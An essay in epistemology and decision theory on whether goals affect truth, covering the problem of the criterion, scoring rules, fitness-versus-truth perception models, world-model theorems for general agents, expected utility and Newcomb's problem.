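To find out whether a claim is true, we need a method that works. But to find out whether a method works, we need to know whether the claims it approves are true. This is the problem of the criterion. Checking the method with a second method doesn't solve it, because the second method needs checking too. *The Problem of the Criterion*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that knowledge can't rest entirely on more knowledge. The usual candidates for what else it rests on are consistency among our beliefs, assumptions that we don't justify, and purposes.

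Worley argues that whether a belief is correct depends on our purposes. In his account, people trust arithmetic, memory and experiments because relying on them helps people get what they want and, ultimately, survive. He concludes that the truth we can know depends on what we care about. One of his examples is an electric kettle that switches itself off at 100°C. The voltage from its thermometer carries information about the water's temperature only because the voltage is part of a system with the goal of boiling the water.

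Two reviewers accept much of this but dispute the conclusion. Stanislav Krym, in *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, agrees that what people know depends on where they direct their efforts. A botanist knows more about plants than about tax law because she cares more about plants, but it doesn't follow that the facts about plants depend on her. A reviewer who writes as TAG makes a similar point in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*. If a claim is true when it corresponds to the world, and truth is separate from usefulness, it is difficult to show that truth depends on what anyone cares about. Worley gave TAG's review a prize, and wrote in *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest* that Krym's hadn't changed his mind.

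Krym also thinks evidence usually overwhelms differences in starting assumptions. Suppose one person begins as if she had seen a coin land heads in 8 of 10 flips, and another as if he had seen 2 heads in 10. Their initial estimates of the chance of heads are 0.8 and 0.2. After 1,000 real flips with 600 heads, her estimate is 608/1,010, or about 0.602, and his is 602/1,010, or about 0.596. TAG is less optimistic about real disputes, where evidence may be scarce and nobody may have thought of the right hypothesis.

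The coin example doesn't solve the problem of the criterion, because both people assume that past flips are a guide to future ones. Without such an assumption they would learn nothing, just as an agent learns nothing if it gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning rewards. Worley is right that evidence alone can't supply this first assumption. However, TAG points out that not all circular support is equally bad. "P, therefore P" would prove anything, including contradictions. Trusting observation because it has worked so far is also circular, but it starts from evidence, and that evidence could have shown observation to be unreliable.

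Even if people choose how to check their beliefs according to their goals, that choice doesn't determine whether the beliefs are true. In the earlier example of a misprinted answer key, the teacher trusted the key because working out every sum again would have taken all evening. That explains why she marked 12,390 wrong, but it had no effect on the sum. The problem of the criterion shows that she could never be completely certain of any key, including one she worked out herself, but a key can only be wrong if there is a right answer.

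Goals can also affect what a state represents, as proponents of success semantics and teleosemantics claim. This is also the most natural lesson to draw from the kettle. Because the kettle's job is to boil water, a certain voltage means that the water has reached 100°C. Given that meaning, the water's temperature determines whether the signal is correct. If limescale on the sensor makes the kettle switch off at 90°C, the signal is false, regardless of what anyone wants.

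Worley might accept most of this. He distinguishes relative truth, the map each agent makes for its own purposes, from absolute truth, the world the map describes. If "the truth that can be known" means the map, his thesis is that goals shape our beliefs, and Krym has little to object to. The thesis is surprising only if it means that goals shape the facts, and the problem of the criterion does not support that claim.

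Goals make some beliefs true. The belief that Alice hates pineapple is true because of her preferences, and a climber's belief that she can make a jump might give her the confidence to make it. Alice's preferences can also change what is in a pizza box, if she phones the shop and orders pepperoni. But her belief that the new box contains pepperoni will be correct only if the shop gets the order right.

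## Whether different goals call for different beliefs

The same belief about the closed pizza box is correct for both Alice and Bob, whatever they want for dinner, but the same beliefs might not serve them equally well. A creature with unusual needs might do best with an unusual picture of the world, or even a false one. If so, agents that are good at getting what they want could disagree about the facts as much as they disagree about what they want.

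### The argument that capable minds converge

Yudkowsky and Soares think that minds with different goals will agree about the facts. Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* starts from the premise that there is only one reality to predict. A forecast's accuracy depends on what happens, whatever the forecaster wants. If two minds start with the same information and both get better at predicting, they put more probability on what actually happens, so their forecasts move toward the truth and therefore toward each other. For example, any system that gets good enough at predicting the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, but not plaid.

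Unlike prediction, steering has a free parameter, the destination. Two equally skilled opposing generals may agree about tomorrow's weather, but more skill won't make them want the same side to win. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which implies, roughly, that any agent that pursues outcomes efficiently acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Observations can show that the probabilities were poor, but the theorem allows any utility function.

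They use Aesop's fox to show what happens when an agent mixes the two up. The fox jumps for grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch them for a tiny fee and the fox refuses. He has either wasted energy jumping for grapes he didn't want or passed up a bargain on grapes he did want.

The premise about starting information is harder to satisfy than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction takes steering, since a physicist has to design experiments and may find halfway through that she needs stronger magnets. Minds with different goals will run different experiments, so they may never have the same information. They will be ignorant of different things, but they should still agree where both have looked carefully.

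The convergence is also true "almost by definition", as Yudkowsky and Soares say, because they define better predictors as those that put more probability on the truth. That leaves open whether "better" has a single meaning, and whether agents with different goals benefit from becoming better in that sense.

### Rules that rank forecasters differently

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the logarithmic rule as roughly the only really good way to score predictions, but other proper scoring rules can reverse its rankings.

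Suppose Carol and Dan forecast what is in a pizza box. Carol gives pepperoni 0.5, mushroom 0.5 and pineapple 0. Dan gives pepperoni 0.45 and the other two 0.275 each. The box contains pepperoni. On the logarithmic rule, where higher is better, Carol gets ln 0.5, about −0.69, and Dan gets ln 0.45, about −0.80, so Carol did better. The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. Lower is better. Carol gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.50, and Dan gets about 0.3025 + 0.0756 + 0.0756, or 0.45, so Dan did better.

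The logarithmic mark depends only on the probability assigned to pepperoni. The Brier rule, which is also proper, penalises Carol for putting all her remaining probability on one wrong topping.

The logarithmic and Brier rules can also rank forecasters differently on yes-or-no events when there are several forecasts to score. Suppose it rains on both Monday and Tuesday. Carol gave rain a probability of 0.99 on Monday and 0.27 on Tuesday, while Dan gave it 0.5 on both days. Carol's logarithmic scores add up to −1.32 and Dan's to −1.39, so Carol wins again under that rule, where higher is better. Dan wins again under the Brier rule, where lower is better, because his squared errors for rain add up to 0.50 and Carol's to 0.53.

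### Two people and an umbrella

The disagreement is easier to understand when someone has to act on the forecasts. In an example from *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017), Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it causes her 1 unit of annoyance if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home causes her 4 units if it rains and none if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is x, her expected annoyance is 2 − x if she takes the umbrella and 4x if she leaves it, so she should take it when x is above 0.4.

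Suppose Bob minds carrying an umbrella for nothing four times as much as he minds getting wet, so his threshold is 0.8. If Alice and Bob rely on Dan's forecasts, she stays dry on both days and he gets wet on both. If they rely on Carol's, both stay dry on Monday and get wet on Tuesday. Dan is therefore the better forecaster for Alice, and Carol is the better one for Bob. Alice and Bob don't disagree about the weather, and they could agree on exactly how far each forecast was from the truth, but they differ over which errors matter.

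Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that something similar lies behind every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event. In Levinstein's version, q is the probability above which a person would act, and m(q) is the weight given to decisions with that threshold. The weight is higher if such decisions are more likely or have higher stakes. The penalties for a forecast of x are

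$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1(1-q)\,m(q)\,dq\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_0(x)=\int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

where g₁ applies if the event happens and g₀ if it doesn't. When it rains, a forecast of x misleads everyone whose threshold is x or higher, and g₁ adds up the cost of their mistakes. Apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper rule comes from some choice of m. Giving every threshold the same weight produces the Brier rule, up to a constant factor. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is greatest near 0 and 1, makes g₁ equal to −ln x, which is the logarithmic rule.

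On the two rainy days, people with thresholds between 0.27 and 0.5 got wet one more time with Carol's forecasts than with Dan's, and people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99 got wet one more time with Dan's than with Carol's. With equal weights, the penalty for these extra mistakes is 0.141 for Carol and 0.125 for Dan. With the logarithmic weights, it is 0.62 for Carol and 0.68 for Dan.

Levinstein concludes that the right rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face. The logarithmic rule roughly suits a homeowner thinking about fire insurance, for whom a chance of 0.01 is very different from 0.0001, though she would do the same thing whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million. He thinks most decisions about rain depend on whether the chance is above or below about a half, so a rule that gives more weight to the middle probabilities is better for them.

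The convergence argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on there being a unique score. Under every strictly proper rule, people get the best expected score by reporting their real probabilities. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster who puts more probability on the truth every time than another does also scores better under every such rule. Alice and Bob would both prefer someone who gave rain 0.99 on both days to either Carol or Dan. The choice of rule matters while forecasters are imperfect, since two equally limited systems trained under different rules might make different mistakes.

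Levinstein's account assumes that a person's beliefs don't affect the event they are about, and that nobody values a belief for its own sake. The second assumption fails for John, who would be happier not knowing that he has cancer.

Someone with only one decision to make can choose correctly even if their estimate is somewhat wrong. Suppose the evidence makes 0.6 the right estimate of the chance of rain. Alice takes her umbrella whether she believes 0.6 or 0.9, and Bob leaves his at home whether he believes 0.6 or 0.3, so neither error changes what they do. But if Alice believed 0.3 or Bob believed 0.9, they would choose wrongly. Only someone who might face a decision at any threshold needs the exact figure.

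### Fitness against truth

Natural selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce, so it might give them perceptions that are useful but inaccurate. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues argue in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) that it generally does. They compare two strategies for choosing between options. A "Truth" animal estimates the most likely state of the world behind each thing it senses, then picks the option whose estimated state has the highest payoff. A "Fitness-only" animal picks the option with the highest average payoff across the possible states.

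In their example there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The best food is a third as common as each of the others. The animal chooses between two signals, say smells. Given smell A, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given smell B, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth animal takes A to be the food worth 4 and B to be the food worth 3, so it chooses A and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal calculates an average payoff of 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so it chooses B.

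Their theorem covers any payoffs and starting probabilities. It implies that, with n possible percepts, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is 1/3 for 4 percepts and 0.98 for 101.

The labels are misleading, however. The Truth animal ignores most of what its evidence shows. It treats smell B as a food worth 3, although there is a one-in-five chance that it's the excellent food. The Fitness-only animal, as Prakash and colleagues define it, uses all the correct probabilities, which are the best forecast under any proper scoring rule. The theorem is a good objection to acting on only the most likely possibility, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't recommend that.

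Prakash and colleagues could reply that an animal doesn't need to calculate probabilities, because evolution could build in the averages, 5 and 6.6. This would work only while the payoffs stayed the same. Suppose the animal's needs changed, so that the food once worth 4 was now worth 10 and the other foods were worth nothing. Smell A would then be worth 6.9 on average, and smell B only 2. An animal that knew the probabilities could work this out, but one that had only the old averages would keep choosing B. Prakash and colleagues do consider changing payoffs, and argue that the comparison still holds because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. But a Fitness-only animal would need the probabilities to recalculate its averages.

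The bound also depends on letting payoffs vary arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next. If payoffs vary smoothly and each percept covers a narrow range of similar states, the payoff of the most likely state is close to the average payoff, so the two strategies do almost equally well.

### More goals, more accurate perception

Simulations provide separate evidence for the fitness view. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) simulated evolutionary competition between perceptual strategies, and in this line of work perception tuned to payoffs usually drove accurate perception to extinction. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that the simulations gave each creature only one task.

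They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog can see only a few colours, it does best to see suitable pools in one colour and pools that are too fresh or too salty in another. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, these colours don't help it find food, because fresh and very salty pools look the same.

Their simulated creatures saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. The mapping counted as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken stretch of the scale, such as red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. About 99% of possible mappings fail this test. In each generation, 1,000 creatures made 100 choices, each time picking the colour with the higher expected payoff for the current task. Those with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each of the 11 colour assignments had a 0.001 chance of flipping in each offspring.

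Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks. With one task, an accurate mapping was the most common one at the end of only 8% of runs. This share rose to 12% with 5 tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. In a separate set of simulations, two tasks could be enough if they were different. Accurate mappings won every time when the two payoff curves overlapped by only about 10%, and 91% of the time when the curves overlapped by about half.

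The result depends on the colours staying the same when the task changes, though some psychologists think that goals can alter what people see. It also depends on similar amounts of the resource having similar payoffs. "Accurate" is a low standard here, since a creature that sees amounts from 1 to 5 as red can't tell 1 from 5.

The frog's original colours aren't obviously false, either. If the second colour means "bad for eggs", as Millikan's theory of content might suggest, it's true of both fresh and very salty pools. The frog doesn't distinguish between the two, and it didn't need to until it got hungry.

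Christopher Peacocke's prey animal is a better example of useful error. A contributor to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes an animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives because of the mistake. The contributor also mentions Adrienne Prettyman's work on real, systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart. But Peacocke's animal could get the same protection by seeing the distance correctly and running away sooner, and it would then also judge distance correctly when it needed to jump a stream.

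This evidence supports the convergence argument for agents with many different goals, but the argument is much weaker for agents with only a few. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung, could manage with perception tuned to that use.

### What an agent needs to know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has several meanings. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each next situation is, given the current situation and the agent's action.

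The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can see everything and doesn't randomise. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem applies if, for every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

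The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and the door swings shut after each attempt. The robot first presses one of two buttons, which commits it either to the door opening at most k times or to its opening more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than k" up to k = 79 and "at most k" from k = 80, the door must open on about 80% of pushes. Each value of k works like a different threshold for taking an umbrella, so a robot that chooses well at all of them can't be far wrong about how often the door opens.

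If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent with at least half the best possible chance of success has δ = 0.5. If P is also 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and at most 0.05 when it can handle goals with 401.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For the same agent with 101 subgoals, an event with a probability of 0.001 could be off by about 0.006, six times its true value, so a rare disaster might be missing from the model. Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities.

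They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the recovered models still had low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem proves only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. It still strongly supports convergence, because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants the agent for. Two robots that are competent at the same wide range of goals in the same factory must contain nearly the same model of it, even if one owner wants to fix the machines and the other wants to break them.

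Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly see. Randomising makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn how its environment works. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem's statement required.

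Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether agents with such uniform competence exist, because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to get through each stage of a task has only 37% of that agent's chance of getting through 100 stages. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent is less than optimal and acts only on its current situation and goal, then whatever level of relative performance we choose, the agent will fall below it on some long enough goal. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small family of goals, so this result doesn't refute their theorem, but it does limit which real agents the theorem describes.

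Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's competence one transition (a step from one situation to another) at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, but its model of other transitions can be completely wrong. For example, an agent that shops online has to know what happens when it logs in or submits the order, but it can be wrong about pages it never needs. Two capable agents with different goals may therefore have accurate models of different parts of the world.

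### Limited attention and high stakes

No finite agent can model everything, so its goals have to influence what it pays attention to. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. They prove that if two environments require incompatible actions at the same point, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them there. For example, a delivery robot might work in two hotels with identical corridors, but with the lift on the left in one and on the right in the other. The robot has to remember which hotel it's in, but it only has to remember which hotel is older if one of its goals depends on that.

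Levinstein similarly gives more weight to accuracy about rain than about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, because almost nobody will ever have to act on the number of grains. Saving effort is also one of the better arguments for perception tuned to payoffs. Mark and colleagues compare such perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which hide the hardware, which saves the user time and energy. But perception can leave something out without getting it wrong, just as a road map can omit contour lines without implying that the country is flat.

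Goals might also affect how much evidence a person needs. Suppose Alice has a severe peanut allergy and Bob merely dislikes peanuts. A waiter who is right 99 times out of 100 tells them both that the sauce contains no peanuts. Bob can reasonably take his word, but Alice should ask the kitchen. Some philosophers conclude that the stakes affect what a person may believe, a view known as pragmatic encroachment. On this view, the same evidence can justify Bob's belief and not Alice's.

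Others would say that Alice and Bob should both be 99% confident and differ only in how confident they need to be before eating, as with the umbrellas. This seems right about degrees of belief. If Alice lowered her estimate to 90% because a mistake would be worse for her, she would make poor bets about the sauce and would count the danger twice when deciding whether to eat. Pragmatic encroachment is more plausible for outright belief, because believing something outright is partly treating the question as settled, and Alice has more reason than Bob to keep it open. If she believes the waiter without checking and the sauce has no peanuts, her belief is still correct, even if she shouldn't have settled on it so soon.

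## What makes an action correct for a given goal

Alice and Bob can agree about the chance of rain and still be right to do different things, because carrying an umbrella bothers him more than it bothers her. Philosophers use the term instrumental rationality for choosing suitable means to one's goals, whatever they are. A burglar who picks a lock quickly shows as much of it as a locksmith does. Even people who agree about an agent's goal and the evidence can disagree about which action is correct, because they can disagree about what it means to serve the goal best.

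### Expected utility

An agent usually has to act before it knows what will happen. On the standard theory, it should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is how likely that outcome is if the agent does A.

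The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone planning a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose staying dry with her hands free has a utility of 10, carrying an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella guarantees 4, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

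Both sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order, so a goal that only ranks outcomes isn't enough to determine the correct action under uncertainty. We also need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

One reason to care about the average is that over many similar, independent gambles, an agent's actual results per gamble will very probably be close to it. This is a good reason for a casino to care about the average, but a weaker one for someone choosing a career, because she won't make the choice often enough for good and bad luck to cancel out.

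### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which give various prizes with known probabilities. In the usual modern version, the theorem assumes that these preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
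- **Transitivity:** if Alice prefers pepperoni pizza to plain and plain to pineapple, she prefers pepperoni to pineapple.
- **Continuity:** some gamble between pepperoni and pineapple is exactly as good to her as a plain pizza for certain.
- **Independence:** if she prefers pepperoni to plain, she also prefers a 30% chance of pepperoni to a 30% chance of plain, as long as the other 70% is the same in both lotteries.

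The theorem shows that any such agent has a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof uses gambles to measure how much the agent values each outcome. Suppose we assign pepperoni pizza a utility of 10 and pineapple 0, and Alice is indifferent between a plain pizza and a gamble with a 60% chance of pepperoni and a 40% chance of pineapple. Plain then has a utility of 6. We can replace the plain pizza in any other lottery with that gamble, so a coin toss between plain and pineapple becomes a 30% chance of pepperoni and a 70% chance of pineapple, with an expected utility of 3. Every lottery over these pizzas reduces in this way to some chance of pepperoni, and Alice prefers the one with the highest chance, which also has the highest expected utility. Starting with numbers other than 10 and 0 would change only the zero point and the unit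 of her utility scale.

The numbers therefore come from Alice's preferences, and the theorem doesn't restrict what those preferences are about. A pebble-sorter can meet all four conditions too. The conditions exclude only certain combinations of preferences, such as preferring pepperoni to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to pepperoni.

Whether rational preferences must meet the conditions is a separate question. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine that gives electric shocks, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, he gets $10,000 each time he turns the machine up, and he can never turn it down. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one below it. But at 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in agony, so he might also reasonably prefer 0 to 1,000, which breaks transitivity. The case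 also shows a danger of such preferences, since acting on them one at a time would leave him in pain he would give up all the money to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists other difficulties, including risk aversion and goods that people can't compare.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent has a utility function in its head. The same preferences can fit a description in which the agent doesn't maximise expected utility and has degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

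### Ten miners and two shafts

A sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck. More surprisingly, an action can be sensible even when it is certain not to be the best one. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses an example taken from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns only the lowest miner, because the water divides between the shafts.

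| Action | Survivors if miners are in A | Survivors if miners are in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, and Kolodny and MacFarlane think most moral theories would imply this. Yet the rescuers know that blocking one of the shafts would have saved everyone.

If we define intelligence as a tendency toward correct outcomes, we have to measure how good the outcomes are on average, rather than how often they are the best available. Suppose two rescue teams each face 1,000 floods like this one. A team that always blocks shaft A gets the best outcome about 500 times and saves about 5,000 miners. A team that always blocks neither shaft saves 9,000 but never gets the best outcome. Counting best outcomes would make the reckless team the more intelligent one, which is absurd.

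### Whether "ought" follows the facts or the evidence

Objectivists hold that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, even though they can't know the miners are there. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this kind of "ought" is useless to someone making a decision. G. E. Moore's defence was that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best action. But this doesn't justify saying that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, because blocking neither is certainly not the best action in light of all the facts.

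Moore's defence also fails for a driver approaching a blind junction. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but she should still slow down. Allan Gibbard's diagnosis is that the objectivist "ought" only ranks the outcomes, while her decision, like the one in the umbrella example, also depends on how bad they are. If she risked hitting a puddle instead of a car, the ranking and the probabilities could be the same, but it might be fine to keep going.

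According to subjectivists, people ought to do whatever is best in light of what they know. This view gives the right answer for the rescuers but makes advice hard to explain. Suppose the rescuers say that they ought to block neither shaft, and someone who saw the miners enter shaft A replies, "No, you ought to block A." She seems to be disagreeing with them, and to be right. But if "ought" refers to what the rescuers know, what they said was already right.

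Perhaps "ought" has both an objective and a subjective sense. Even then, if the rescuers objectively ought to block shaft A, it seems to follow that they objectively ought to block a shaft, and they could know this without knowing which one to block. The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) argues that this doesn't follow, because they might block the wrong shaft and make things worse.

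Kolodny and MacFarlane think two senses aren't enough. In another version of the case, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will behave. She knows that blocking A would guarantee nine survivors, while blocking B or blocking neither would save either everyone or no one. She will naturally say that the rescuers ought to block A. She must mean that this is the best action given what she knows, since it is neither the best given all the facts nor the best given what the rescuers know.

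The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a more flexible approach, in which what someone ought to do is relative to a body of information. The rescuers ought to block shaft A, say, relative to the facts, but neither shaft relative to their own information. Kolodny and MacFarlane object to letting the conversation determine which information counts, because good advice can come from anyone, even physicists in the next shaft who happen to hear the miners. If the relevant information includes everything that anyone might know, "ought" becomes useless to the rescuers again.

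Their own solution is to deny that modus ponens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and "P" together imply Q, always holds. They accept that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. But they deny that this, together with the fact that the miners are in A, implies that the rescuers ought to block A. They argue that the rule remains safe in most ordinary reasoning.

A definition of intelligence can avoid the dispute about the word by specifying which information determines whether an action is correct. If the facts determine it, a team that blocks the right shaft by luck acts correctly, and a cautious team that blocks neither never does. The evidence a team has is a better standard for judging a single decision, but the standard must also cover decisions about gathering evidence. If the rescuers could locate the miners by shouting down the shafts, with no drawback, they could save ten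 people instead of nine. Failing to shout would be a mistake, even if blocking neither shaft was the right decision afterward.

The agent's beliefs are a worse standard for correct action than its evidence. A rescuer who dreams that the miners are in shaft A, and is sure the dream is right, will think it best to block A. But if he acts on such dreams over many floods, he will save only five miners on average. We can tell from average results that he and the team that never shouts are choosing badly, without having to examine their reasons.

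### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a problem in which people who agree about the goal and the evidence still disagree about what to do. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the player's choice. She put the million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The player knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

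A player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and the player can't change that now. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. If the player thinks the million is there with probability x, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $1,000,000x, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000x + $1,000.

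Both arguments use expected utility but interpret P_A(o) differently. In evidential decision theory, it is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does A, and taking one box is evidence that the million is there. In causal decision theory, it depends only on what A would cause. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 31% of the 1,071 who answered favoured one box and 39% favoured two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two.

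Evidential decision theory looks worse in a similar problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is then bad news, so a simple evidential theory tells people who would enjoy it to abstain, even though abstaining can't remove the lesion. (Some defenders reply that someone who feels the urge to smoke has already had the bad news, but the same reply can lead them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

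Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. It holds that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function that other things may also be computing. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor's model of the player gives the same answer as the player, so the player should take one box. A lesion isn't a model of anyone's reasoning, so an agent in the smoking problem should smoke.

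### Whether rational agents should win

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky turns this into a principle in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*: "Rational agents should WIN." If one way of choosing reliably leads to a million dollars and another to a thousand, he thinks we should revise our idea of what is reasonable instead of taking comfort in having followed it.

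David Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that they were never offered the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational. James Joyce gives the same answer through a two-boxer named Rachel. She admits that she would like to be the kind of person for whom the predictor puts a million in the box, but says that this is a wish for better options, not a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

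Wells makes the reply more precise in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Suppose an observer puts a million dollars in the closed box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month will get much richer than a green-eyed player who takes both, but she still gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wealth is evidence of good choices only if the players had equal opportunities. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor likewise gives better opportunities to people whose brains have whatever property she looks for.

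Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a game is unfair if it rewards people for their genes, or for how they reach a decision. But they think that Newcomb's predictor rewards only the predicted choice, and that anyone can get the million dollars by predictably taking one box. Whether they are right depends on how the predictor makes her predictions.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that theorists often say one theory performs better without defining good performance. He measures a theory by the average result if everyone in a population were made to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor can detect which theory people follow, so that switching everyone from a one-boxing theory to a two-boxing theory raises the chance of a two-box prediction from 1% to 99%. Each person gains $1,000 from the open box but loses an average of $980,000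 from the closed one. If the predictor relies only on things the switch wouldn't change, such as age and education, the predictions stay the same and everyone gains $1,000. The two theories tie if the switch raises the chance of a two-box prediction by 0.1 percentage points.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also starts from how the predictor works. He argues that people could build a moderately accurate predictor using statistical patterns, and that players facing it should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, he argues, would have to simulate the player's thoughts. Players then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and a simulated player's choice affects what goes in the box, so even causal decision theorists should take one box.

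The demand to win doesn't always favour evidential decision theory. Wells describes a game in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. Players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is better, and earns $1,000 on average. But there is also a light, controlled by a reliable predictor. She turns it on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the player to take it for free, and off if it contains the bill and she expects the player to pay. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to decide.

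If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, paying proves that the box contains the cheque, for a profit of $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and yields about $2,667 on average, so an evidential decision theorist pays. She also pays if the light is off, because paying reduces her expected loss from $4,000 to $3,667. If she can foresee this, she will give up $2,000 beforehand to avoid looking at the light, and will lose $1,000 per game on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000. Everyone faces the same coin, so unequal opportunities don't explain the difference.

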